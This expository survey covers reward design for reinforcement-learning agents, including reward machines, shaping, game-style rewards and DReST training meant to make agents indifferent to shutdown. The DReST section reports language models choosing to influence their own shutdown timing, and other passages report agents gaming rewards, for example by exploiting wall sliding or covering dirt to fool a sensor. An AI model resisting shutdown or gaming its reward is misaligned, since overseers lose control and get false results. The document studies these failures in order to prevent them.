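The solution is easiest to see when the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next. Suppose a robot makes one choice between options worth 4 and 2, and the designer wants it to choose the second. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the first to about 3 and raises the second to slightly over 3. Measured by Euclidean distance, its size is about 1.4, compared with 2 for raising the second option alone. The designer could leave another unwanted option worth 1 unchanged. Banihashem and colleagues prove the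 general version, in which the designer lowers every unwanted reward above a certain threshold to that threshold and raises the wanted one just past it.

When a choice takes several steps, the designer can spread the change across them, so that each step's reward changes less. Suppose both routes to the trophy go through the same doorway, so they share their last step. Changing the reward for that step would affect both routes equally, which leaves five steps to adjust on route A and seven on route B. Lowering the reward for each of the five by 1/6 and raising it for each of the seven by 1/6 closes the gap of 2, and the change has a Euclidean norm of about 0.58. A slightly larger change puts route B ahead. No step earns enough to make loitering worthwhile, so this also avoids the problem with the central-cell bonus.

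Often a designer has no single target policy in mind and may accept several actions in each state, leaving the agent to do whatever works best among them. Banihashem and colleagues call a policy admissible if it takes only acceptable actions. The designer then wants the smallest change to the reward that makes every nearly optimal policy admissible. The full version of their problem also takes account of how well the agent does at the original task.

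Accepting more policies can't increase the smallest change needed, since the designer could still aim for any one of them. But it makes that change much harder to find, because its size depends on which policy the designer steers towards. With three acceptable actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion acceptable policies. The paper proves that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also provide fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones.

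Even a good approximation is hard to find. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell problems whose cheapest change costs at most ξ from those where it costs more than

ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. To give a sense of scale, with 100 states and 4 actions the factor approaches 20 as p approaches zero.

This hardness result is for the worst case and concerns finding the smallest change to the reward. A designer who doesn't care how much the reward changes can simply put a heavy penalty on every inadmissible action. The hardness also disappears when actions don't affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. For the general problem, the paper's method takes one admissible policy at a time, calculates how much the reward must change to force it, and uses local search to look for a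 policy that needs a smaller change.

### Behaviours that need memory

A Markov reward depends only on the state, action and next state, not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and co-authors, 2021) considers three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient procedures that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

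For example, suppose a corridor has two sections, and a robot can keep to the left or the right in each. The designer accepts either side, as long as the robot doesn't switch. The state records only which section the robot is in, so a Markov reward consists of four numbers, l₁ and r₁ for the first section and l₂ and r₂ for the second. The acceptable paths return l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, while the unacceptable ones return l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable paths return more than both unacceptable ones.

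The designer could make "left, then left" the best path, but this would needlessly rule out keeping to the right. The impossibility also depends on what the state contains. If the state recorded which side the robot was on, the designer could penalise a change of side.

The two-route example already relied on this kind of memory. Its original bonus was a single reward of 3 for arriving by route B. If both routes use the same doorway, the last step looks identical on each, so a Markov reward can't give the bonus on only one route.

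A reward machine adds the missing memory. Levina and colleagues describe it as a small state machine that runs alongside the environment. Events such as reaching an object move the machine from one state to another, and the reward depends on both the event and the machine's state. For the lump sum, two states and an end state are enough.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Extra reward |
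|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet in the centre | Robot enters a central cell | Has been in the centre | 0 |
| Not yet in the centre | Robot reaches the goal | End | 0 |
| Has been in the centre | Robot enters a central cell | No change | 0 |
| Has been in the centre | Robot reaches the goal | End | 3 |

Route B is ahead by 1, as before. The robot gains nothing by stepping back and forth in the centre, because it receives the lump sum only once, on arrival. Any lump sum above 2, however large, makes route B better than route A. A lump sum also works when there are only two central cells, where no bonus per cell could.

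The designer still has to choose the events carefully. In this example, entering the centre and returning to route A would add four steps, twice as many as route B adds. On a map where central cells lay beside the wall, a short detour might earn the bonus. The designer would then have to require more, such as entering all four central cells, which would take more machine states.

The agent must also observe the machine's current state. If it treats each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state, the reward depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is Markov again. Standard algorithms then keep their usual guarantees, although there are more states to learn about.

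Algorithms by Icarte and his co-authors use the machine's structure to reduce the training needed. The rewards in every machine state are known, so a single real step can update the agent's estimates for all of them. Another approach trains one policy for each transition of the machine and another to choose the next transition, but it can miss the best complete path. On one of Levina and colleagues' maps, the agent could go to either of two objects of type a, 20 and 21 steps away. It chose the nearer one, which made the whole trip to a, b and c take 40 steps instead of 32.

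### Rewarding a random choice

Memory in the reward also makes it possible to train an agent to choose at random. Suppose a designer wants a game character to take each route half of the time, so that players can't predict it. If the routes return x and y under a Markov reward, a character that takes the first with probability q has an expected return of

qx + (1 − q)y.

The expected reward from choosing randomly between two routes is an average of their rewards, so it can't exceed the larger one. If the designer sets the rewards so that the routes tie, always taking route A is just as good as choosing randomly. A random choice can therefore equal the best deterministic one but never beat it, as long as the agent can see everything its reward depends on.

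Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) found a way around this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They worry that advanced AI agents with the wrong goals might resist being shut down, because most goals are easier to achieve by continuing to run. They propose training agents to have no preference about how long they run, while still preferring better outcomes to worse ones within any given length of time. They define an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. So they need a reward that makes random choice between run lengths strictly better than any fixed choice.

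Their reward makes repetition less valuable. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and on each round it may choose a shorter or a longer run. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run earn the same before the discount. This reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

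The effect appears even with two rounds, two lengths and λ = 0.9. The agent earns 1 for a perfect first round. In the second, the exponent is 1 − 0.5 if it repeats its choice and 0 − 0.5 if it switches, so it earns about 0.949 for repeating or 1.054 for switching. An agent that always picks the long run gets 1.949 in total. An agent that tosses a fair coin each round repeats its choice half the time and averages 2.001. Any bias in the coin makes repetition more likely and lowers the average, so a fair coin is the best of the coin-tossing policies.

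An agent that remembered its first choice could do better still by always switching, for a total of 2.054, so the designers have to prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Because the reward depends on earlier choices that the agent can't recall, the agent does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected return over two or more rounds picks each length equally often and collects as much as it can within each length.

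The test used a grid where a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. Ten agents were trained on DReST and ten on the plain value of the coins, each for 131,072 rounds. "Neutrality" is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 for a fixed choice and 1 for an even split between two lengths. "Usefulness" is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

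| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coin value | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The agents with the ordinary reward almost always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half of the time and collected the right coin in either case. The usefulness score does not show the resulting difference in return, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. An agent that splits its runs evenly and collects the best coin each time averages 2.5, compared with 3 for one that always presses the button. The choice of measure was deliberate, since counting total coins would favour agents that always prolong their run.

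In a large real task, the correct value of m may be unknown, so the experiment omitted m and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A neutrality of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89% to 11%, so the choice was still random but could be quite lopsided. A smaller λ would penalise repetition more and tolerate larger differences between the coins' values.

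In these tests, each agent was a table of action probabilities trained on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small grids, many of them rotated or reflected copies, and tested them on 200 grids from designs the networks had never seen. DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents trained with the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues hypothesise that acting at random made the networks less likely to memorise their training grids.

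They also trained a language model on written versions of the grids, with five courses of action to choose from. It scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality on new prompts. A later overview, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), describes the gridworld agents in this work as near-optimal on both measures. That overstates the performance of networks that scored about 0.75 on unfamiliar grids, although it would fit the earlier single-grid results.

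These scores don't settle whether such an agent would leave its off switch alone. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose run lengths at random would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They reason that resisting would normally leave the agent worse off in some way, and that an agent with no preference between two lengths has no reason to accept that loss to get one of them. They compare resisting to deciding by coin toss and then paying to have the coin biased. The argument depends on several further assumptions about how advanced agents choose under uncertainty, and they call it somewhat speculative.

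*Towards shutdownable agents*, a newer summary of the follow-up work posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a direct test. Two language models, Qwen and Llama, could influence when shutdown happened, but only by giving something up. This situation had not come up in their training. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 before DReST training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before the training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards. If the argument held fully for these models, the probabilities would be close to zero.

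## What happened when designers rewarded a particular path or way of moving?

Aytemiz and colleagues built the wall-avoiding robot from the opening example in a simple simulation, where a circular agent had to get around two rectangular walls to reach a goal. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal as quickly as possible. It learned to take the shortest path, bumping into the walls and dragging along them. The agent loses nothing by doing this, but the movement looks odd on screen, as Microsoft shows with a human-controlled character in the game *Bleeding Edge*.

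The usual remedy is a penalty for being close to a wall. Too much weight on the penalty kept the agent too far from the walls, as in the opening example. Adjusting the weight helped only up to a point, because the team wanted the agent to move like a human player, not just keep its distance from walls, and they had no formula for human-like movement.

One method lets the designer teach a style by choosing between examples. An agent already trained on the task produces short stretches of movement. The designer sees two side by side and picks the one closer to the desired style, or marks them as equal. A second neural network learns from these choices to predict how much of the style each state shows, and its prediction becomes the added reward term. The agent then trains on the combined reward and produces new movements for the designer to compare. Starting from a trained agent saves most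 of the computation, and designers can add different styles to the same agent.

The team counted training as successful if the agent reached the goal in an acceptable time and kept a large enough average distance from the nearest wall. Training succeeded with only fifty comparisons, but the test was easy because designers can measure distance from a wall and write it directly into a reward. Preferences matter most for styles that nobody can write down as a reward, such as stealth, and the study did not test such a style. Microsoft lists a study with real users as future work.

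The first attempts to combine the learned style reward with the task reward failed because the agent abandoned the task to pursue the style reward. In one video it ignores the goal and moves to the spot farthest from any wall. A bonus above 1 for each central cell had the same effect in the two-route example.

Potential-based shaping solved this problem. Microsoft reports that the task reward then stayed high and the desired style appeared, but gives no figures for the comparison.

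The designer still had to choose a ratio between the two rewards, and a ratio of four to one has no obvious meaning in a game. The team therefore let the designer set a minimum task reward instead. If the agent loses 1 point per second, for example, a minimum of −15 means that it has to arrive within 15 seconds. A scheduler adjusts the weight on the style reward throughout training. Microsoft describes the rule in words, which amount to

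w = w_max × (J − T) / (J₀ − T).

J is the agent's current task reward, J₀ is its task reward before it learns the style, and T is the minimum task reward. The weight starts at its maximum and falls linearly as the task reward drops, reaching zero at T.

The trained agent began with a task reward of 150, and the team tried five minimum task rewards from 150 down to 110. In each run, the task reward ended near the chosen minimum. The lower the minimum, the farther the agent kept from the walls on average. With a minimum of 150, it barely moved away from them, because any drop from its starting task reward switched off the style reward. This result follows from the schedule and is not evidence that the style was hard to learn.

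A minimum of this kind gives the scheduler the largest return gap the designer will accept. It works less well when the agent has only a few routes to choose from. In the two-route example with a minimum of 2, the style weight drops to zero as soon as the agent takes route B. Route A then becomes better again, so the agent has a reason to switch back. The designer would have to set a lower minimum, such as 0, which leaves half of the maximum weight in place on route B. In open space, the agent can move away from the wall by small amounts, so the weight can settle at an intermediate value.

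### A style that shaping should not produce

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so an agent that fully learned its combined reward should have gone back to the walls. Aytemiz and colleagues write that the technique "doesn't change resulting agent behavior" and only makes that behaviour easier to reach. This can't be right for a fully trained agent, because a potential-based reward, unlike a plain style reward, can't make the central path optimal.

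In the runs with a minimum, the agent gave up as much as 40 of its 150 points, and it kept farther from the walls the more it gave up. This counts against one possible explanation of the result, that the central path and the path near the wall earned almost the same task reward, so a small error in learning could determine which one the agent took. Microsoft does not state whether these runs used shaping, but they probably did, because it presents the schedule as a further improvement on the shaped agent.

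Incomplete training is more plausible. The agent started with value estimates from its earlier training, before the style reward existed. Shaping lowers the true value of each state by Φ(s), and the old estimates do not include this change. Until the agent corrects them, every move into more open space looks better than it is, and the agent drifts towards the centre. Once the estimates are right, this effect disappears and the agent should return to the wall. If training stopped before then, the agent would still show the style. (This assumes an algorithm that relies on value estimates, as many do.)

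The formula itself may also be responsible. Microsoft describes subtracting the previous step's style reward at each step but does not mention the discount factor. If the team left it out, the agent received

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is the correct shaping term. The rest is an ordinary style reward with a small weight, 1% of the original if γ = 0.99. It can make a central path optimal, as the same omission did for route B earlier. The small weight would also explain why the team found the ratio so much easier to set, since an agent is far less likely to abandon the goal for a style reward a hundred times smaller. Other details, such as failing to set the potential to zero when an episode ends, could have a similar effect.

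A missing discount factor fits the published account best, because it would produce a lasting change in style and a lasting drop in task reward. Aytemiz and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, but they could do so by stopping preference collection, holding the weight constant and continuing training. An agent that had not finished learning would then drift back to the walls, whereas one trained without the discount factor would stay in the middle.

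### Rewards for following a line

In car racing, engineers can compute a good path before the car moves. In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) tested whether a reward based on such a path leads to faster laps. They simulated one-tenth-scale racing cars on a single track. A fixed program steered each car along a precomputed line, and a neural network learned to correct the steering, mainly to avoid obstacles.

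Every network earned 1 for finishing a lap and −1 for crashing. Most also earned an added reward on each step. One version rewarded progress along a reference line. Another combined speed and position,

0.04 × speed along the line − 0.004 × distance from the line,

with speed measured relative to the car's maximum and distance relative to the track's width. The reference was either the centre of the track or the line of minimum curvature, on which the car steers as little as possible and which is usually close to the fastest. The last version simply penalised steering. The table shows average lap times, and how many of 1,000 laps with random obstacles each car finished.

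| Added reward | Empty track | With obstacles | Laps finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress, minimum-curvature line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed and position, centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed and position, minimum-curvature line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

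Every added reward made the car faster. When there were obstacles, the speed-and-position reward with the minimum-curvature line gave the best time, but the car crashed on 57 of 1,000 laps. With the centre line as reference, the car was 0.6 seconds slower and crashed once. With the steering penalty, the car stayed in the middle of the track and took a long path through the corners, although the penalty was meant to produce a minimum-curvature path without anyone having to compute it.

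The progress-reward results give a reason to doubt Evans and colleagues' conclusion that the minimum-curvature line makes for faster driving. Progress over a full lap adds up to 0.5 whichever line the designer uses, so both versions of the reward should make almost the same driving optimal. Yet on the empty track the centre-line version was 1.1 seconds faster, a bigger difference than the choice of line made under the speed-and-position reward. If two nearly equivalent rewards can produce such different lap times, a gain of 0.6 or 1 second could also be due to chance, particularly as the study appears to have trained only one network per reward.

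They also suggest that the speed-and-position reward did better than the progress reward because it accounts for velocity. But speed along a line is progress per unit of time, so the two measure nearly the same thing. They differ more obviously in size, since a car earns more from 13 steps at full speed under the first reward than from a whole lap of progress under the second.

None of the networks matched the fixed program running alone, which lapped the empty track in 7.2 seconds. If a designer already has the line and the track has no obstacles, it is better to have the car follow the line directly.

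### When the shortest path is not the fastest

A robot that can steer while moving may save time by curving widely around a corner instead of taking the shortest path, which would require it to stop and turn on the spot. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, suspected that a common navigation reward discourages such curves. Under this reward, the robot earns 1 for every metre by which it shortens its remaining route, loses 0.01 on every step and earns 2.5 on arrival. They compared this reward with a version in which the distance reward fades to zero over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. They kept the distance reward early in training because an untrained robot would otherwise learn to end each episode immediately to avoid the step penalty.

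Each run's score was the fastest possible time divided by the robot's actual time, multiplied by 100, or zero if the robot failed. Fading out the distance reward raised the average score from 82.2 to 88.9 for a steering robot with six possible actions, and from 81.4 to 86.0 for one with 15. The average hardly changed for a robot that could only turn on the spot, going from 65.8 to 66.0. The steering robots reached the goal more often and were also faster on the episodes that all the robots completed.

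Yokoyama and colleagues believe that the original reward had encouraged short paths at the expense of fast ones. This explanation has two problems. The distance reward is a change in potential, so it adds up to the starting distance on any route that reaches the goal. A robot that starts 8 metres away earns about 8 whether it takes the shortest path or a faster curve. Only the step penalty separates the two, and it favours the faster one. (Discounting complicates this slightly, by favouring routes that reduce the distance early.)

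The other problem is that the paths did not get longer. On the shared episodes, the paper's path-length score, which is the shortest possible length divided by the actual one, rose from 90.7 to 91.6 for the six-action robot and stayed at 89.7 for the other. The robots wasted less time on routes of about the same length. The size of the rewards may be the reason. Ten wasted steps reduce the total reward by only 0.1, which has little influence on learning next to a distance reward of 8, but more when the only other reward is 2.5 for arriving.

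For their tests on a real robot, Yokoyama and colleagues also stopped the simulated robot from sliding along walls it hit, which many simulators allow. Earlier research had found that robots often exploit sliding in training and then collide much more in the real world. Without sliding, a robot stops when it touches a wall, so scraping along walls slows it down and the task reward alone discourages it. The same change might have moved Microsoft's agent off the walls, though probably only far enough to avoid touching them.

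### A path to consult, with no reward for following it

A designer can also show the agent a path without changing the reward. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (Haro, Richter and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that navigates with a depth camera. The robot also receives a suggested path of 15 waypoints, which may come from an inaccurate map. Its reward covers reaching the goal, smooth movement, collisions and tilting, but not staying on the path. During training, some of the suggested paths contained detours and random errors so that the robot would learn when to ignore a suggested path.

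The tests used up to 2,250 simulated runs of the robot. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot took, with failed runs counted as zero.

| Suggested path | Goal reached | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier planner) | 83% | 0.75 |
| Optimal | 87% | 0.82 |
| Noisy, with long detours | 83% | 0.74 |

A good path therefore helped, and a bad one did almost no harm, but this depended on the training paths. Haro and colleagues also trained a robot that saw only optimal paths, and it learned to follow them rigidly even though it earned no reward for doing so. When they gave it bad paths, it reached 63% of goals within 10 metres and only 5% of those 60 to 70 metres away. The robot trained on imperfect paths reached 89% and 70% at those distances.

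The second robot also earned a small bonus for shortcuts, given when its position along the suggested path jumped ahead by more than a set amount in one step, as happens when it cuts across a detour. The bonus made little difference for goals up to 60 metres away. Beyond that, the robot reached 70% of goals with it and 54% without it. The bonus has the same weakness as the bicycle reward, in that it rewards jumping ahead without penalising falling back, so a robot could in principle collect it repeatedly by crossing between two arms of a detour. Haro and colleagues do not report that this happened.

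The designers also took the robot into a university building and suggested paths that avoided stairs where possible. It travelled more than 90 metres on each of two routes, passing corridors that would have been about as long but had more stairs. Their preference influenced the route without appearing in the reward.

In this case the alternatives were similar in length, so following the suggestion added little distance. The robot had also learned to leave the suggested path whenever it found a better way to the goal, so it would probably ignore a suggestion to take route B if it could see that route A was shorter. Haro and colleagues did not train a comparable robot with a path-following reward, so we can't tell from the study which method gives the designer more control.

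### Styles that a user can adjust

Designers normally have to retrain an agent each time they change a reward weight to adjust its style. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, avoided this by training one agent on many weightings. They tested it in a turn-based shooting game in which three heroes fight five enemies for up to ten turns. At the start of each training episode, a program chose random weights for events such as stabbing an enemy, hitting one with a shot or winning the game. The agent received these weights as part of its observations.

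The designer chooses the weights after training. A "sniper", for example, earns 2.5 for hitting an enemy with a shot, loses 1 for each stab and earns 10 for a win. The agent's state has to include the weights because the same stab might earn 3 in one episode and lose 1 in the next. Including them makes the reward Markov again, much as including the reward machine's memory did. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues report that this agent could outperform separately trained agents even at extreme styles.

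Sony's coachable agents, described by Capobianco and colleagues, also receive their style weights as input, but in much more complex games. In *Gran Turismo*, one style penalises tyre wear and another penalises fuel use. At the strongest settings, the car could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but each lap took two to three seconds longer. A driver might accept slower laps for more choice over when to stop. With a negative weight, the penalty for tyre wear becomes a reward, and the car learns to slide sideways through corners.

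Another style controls how much room the car leaves its opponents. The user sets a margin of up to 2 metres lengthwise and up to 1 metre sideways, and the car loses reward in proportion to how far it intrudes. For example, if the sideways margin is 1 metre and the car comes within 0.4 metres of an opponent, the sideways part of the penalty is 0.6. Cars with larger margins collided less, but they also overtook less and won less often.

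Capobianco and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to walk with one of three arm poses and a chosen step length. The humanoid matched the requested arm pose and step length in about 95% of cases. One trained without style rewards walked faster, but it never matched the arm pose and matched the step length only about 5% of the time. The step-length reward needed several extra rules, including limits on how much each foot could contribute to a stride. Without these rules, the humanoid could have earned the reward with a "vibrating" gait, like the soccer robot that vibrated next to the ball.

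### What each style cost in combat

The largest test used *Horizon Forbidden West*, in which the agent fights animal-like machines. The 18 styles in this test cover fighting with a spear, setting traps, using each of six weapons, causing seven kinds of elemental damage such as fire or frost, and removing three kinds of parts from the enemy. Many of these styles conflict, so the researchers gave only one style a nonzero weight in 87% of training episodes. Performance dropped significantly when they instead sampled all the weights independently.

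The training algorithm also recalculated the rewards for each battle's actions under four other style settings, so the agent could learn from spear fighting, for example, what not to do when the user asks for traps. Without this step, the agent won less often and followed the requested style less closely.

Capobianco and colleagues trained five agents with different random seeds and ran 57,000 battles. With no style requested, the agents won 99.8% of the time, mostly with an explosive weapon called Skykiller. When told to avoid that weapon, they still won 97%. Avoiding it reduces the return only slightly because other weapons work nearly as well. When told to fight with the spear, the agents did 90% of their damage with it and won 83% of their battles.

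The range of weights also reflects how far a style departs from what the agent would do anyway. The maximum weight per point of damage was 0.3 for Skykiller, which the agent already preferred, compared with 7.5 for the spear and 30 for a weapon called the Icestorm Boltblaster. Agents told to use the Boltblaster dealt essentially all of their damage with it and won 88% of their battles.

The user can choose a lower weight to win more often. As the researchers varied the weight on spear fighting, the win rate ranged from nearly 100% down to 40%. They do not explain why 40% is so far below the 83% from the main test, which used a weight close to the maximum, but they may have used harder enemies. The style rewards are combined in a weighted sum, so some compromises, like the balanced policy in the earlier example, may be impossible to reach at any weight.

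Some style rewards did not match what the designers wanted. Agents earned a reward for each enemy part they detached or destroyed. They learned to use Skykiller's explosive ammunition, which often removed several parts at once. This more than doubled the number of parts removed, but Capobianco and colleagues call it a crude strategy.

Against the very weakest enemies, 57 of 1,140 recorded battles ran out of time, although the agent never lost one. The researchers attribute this to the reward for removing parts, which was worth far more than the little damage needed to destroy such an enemy. The agent apparently kept chasing the enemy for a perfect shot.

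The elemental styles specified less about how the agent should fight. The agent earned reward for damage done with any weapon while the enemy was, for example, burning or frozen. The five trained agents each settled on a different combination of weapons and ammunition. Any of them would satisfy a designer who only cares that the enemy is burning, but a designer who wants a particular weapon used would need to add another reward term.

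Capobianco and colleagues also trained specialist agents, each on a single style, to see how much an agent loses by learning all the styles. In the table, "style" is the share of damage done in the requested way or, for canisters, the share removed.

| Requested style | General agent: style | General agent: wins | Specialist: style | Specialist: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | 0.90 | 83% | 0.92 | 86% |
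| Traps | 0.98 | 92% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 88% | 1.00 | 91% |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 99% | 0.56 | 71% |
| Canister removal | 0.37 | 96% | 0.34 | 65% |

For the first three styles, specialists won slightly more often than the general agent and followed the style about as closely. The shock specialist did more of its damage in the requested way but won far fewer battles, so it may have made a different trade-off between style and winning. The canister specialist did worse on both measures, so a different trade-off can't explain its results. It trained only on that style but missed a better policy that the general agent found. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles led the general agent to explore more and learn more useful internal representations of the game.

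## Why can the learner miss the behaviour that the reward makes best?

A designer can use the return gaps and thresholds in the earlier sections to work out which policy is optimal under the combined reward. Training starts from some other policy and improves it in small steps, and it can stall well short of the optimum, as it did for the canister specialist in *Horizon Forbidden West*. Some algorithms provably avoid this in the long run, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A robot or game character with limited training doesn't come close to doing that.

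### Why the agent may never try route B

In the earlier example, the robot earns a lump sum of 3 if it passes through the centre and then reaches the goal. Route A returns 4 and route B returns 5. A robot that already knows route A and explores by making occasional random moves may stray into the centre. It will then usually go straight back to route A, which adds four steps and makes its return 4 − 4 + 3 = 3. This is less than the 4 it gets by staying on route A, so it learns to avoid the centre.

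To find route B, the agent would have to make several unfamiliar moves in a row. If one move in ten is random and there are four directions, the probability of a particular random move is 0.025, and a particular sequence of three comes up about once in 64,000 attempts. The lump sum removed the incentive to loop, but it made the preferred route harder to find than a bonus for each central cell would, because the agent receives some of the per-cell bonus as soon as it enters the centre.

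An agent can also try the better behaviour and still reject it. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze with an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder goal worth 1, and reaching either one ends the episode. An agent that always reaches the easy goal averages 0.5, while one that heads for the harder goal and reaches it with probability p averages p. The easy goal is therefore the better choice until the agent can reach the harder one more than half of the time, but it can't gain that skill without practice. The return gap doesn't reflect this difficulty because it compares the best version of each behaviour, rather than the versions the learner can currently manage.

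Mguni and colleagues' remedy, ROSA, adds a second learning agent, the Shaper, which decides where to give the first agent extra reward. The Shaper is rewarded when the first agent collects more reward or visits unfamiliar states, and penalised each time it switches the extra reward on. The extra rewards have a form similar to potential-based shaping, so they don't change the optimal policies. In the maze, the Shaper learned to place reward along the path to the better goal. Partway through training, the first agent began to reach the easy goal less often and the better one more often.

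A similar effect appeared on a plain 25-by-25 grid. TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, at first did equally well with and without the Shaper. Later, TRPO alone appeared to get stuck on a suboptimal policy, while TRPO with the Shaper kept improving. But the method works well only if the designer sets the switching cost within a certain range, roughly 0.01 to 0.1 in the paper's test, so it replaces one tuning problem with another. A designer who wants route B would also have to give ROSA the combined reward as its task.

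### When shaping hurts

Potential-based shaping should help with exploration, since it gives the agent feedback long before it reaches a distant goal. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, show that it often doesn't. They consider policy-gradient algorithms, which play an episode and then make each action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it. Shaping lowers the return from a state by Φ(s), whichever action the agent took there. Gupta and colleagues prove that the average update is therefore the same as without shaping, and that individual updates can become noisier. Noisier updates mean slower learning. (A well-chosen potential can also reduce the noise, because subtracting a good estimate of the return is a standard way to do so.)

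Their experiments suggest a more severe failure. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score up to 500. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the best scores are close to 1. The added term rewarded high speed in one MountainCar test and, in the other tests, actions that matched either a known good policy or a known bad one. The table gives the final scores for three ways of using each term, including their own two-level method.

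| Task and added term | Plain sum | Potential-based | Two-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good actions | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, bad actions | 9.0 | 500 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, good actions | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, high speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With the potential-based version, the CartPole agent performed badly when given good advice and perfectly when given bad advice. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a good action earns a bonus of c, two good actions in a row change the reward by γc − c, which is negative. They write that they used this formula because there is no prescribed way to build a potential from a term that depends on the action.

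Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan's extension of the theorem includes a step that adds Φ(s, a) back. If the agent skips this step, an action with a bonus of c looks worse by c. The agent then learns the opposite of the advice, which matches the CartPole scores. These results are therefore weak evidence against potential-based shaping in its correct form. The correct form would not have helped much either, because adding Φ(s, a) back would cancel the advice entirely in this kind of algorithm. None of this clearly explains the zero for high speed, which may depend only on the state.

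### Adjusting an imperfect term during training

The two-level method treats the added term as a suggestion. The agent trains on

r = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × added term,

where φ₁ is a learned bonus and φ₂ and φ₃ are learned weights that can differ between states. At the inner level, an ordinary algorithm trains a policy on r. At the outer level, the method changes the φs so that the policy which comes out of this training earns more task reward. It also learns the discount factor and favours low values, because a policy can do well with a low discount factor only if the reward gives useful feedback straight away.

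The difficulty is to predict how a small change in the reward would alter the trained policy, without repeating the training for every change. Gupta and colleagues assume that the inner training has settled, so its average update is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy's parameters θ must shift until the average update is zero again, which gives

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A.

A measures how the update changes with the reward, and H measures how it changes with the policy. Multiplying the effect of φ on θ by the effect of θ on the task return shows which way to move φ.

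One method learns how much weight to give an added reward. It was tested on a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 50 for entering the central cell. A bonus this large rewards the agent for looping through that cell. The method learned a negative weight for the bonus, which penalised the agent for entering the cell.

This would be the wrong result for a designer who wants route B. The outer level scores policies by the task reward alone, so it would cancel any term meant to lower task return. To keep the preference, the designer would have to include it in the outer level's reward. The method would then search for the training reward that best leads the agent to route B, which may differ from the reward that defines the designer's goal.

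A learner can miss the behaviour that the reward makes best, as Gupta and colleagues found with a simulated running animal. The agent received a reward for moving forward and a small penalty for the force in its joints. Ordinary algorithms learned well with the usual penalty but made no progress when it was four times larger, while the two-level method still learned. This is probably because an untrained agent's clumsy movements bring penalties and little reward, so it scores better by keeping still. Designers who tune a weight by hand may therefore be fitting it to one algorithm's weaknesses, which a later section discusses.

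### The cleaning robot that covered the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example where the reward clearly favours the intended behaviour but the agent still falls short. A robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The true objective, which the agent never observes, is the number of units that reach the bin within 40 steps.

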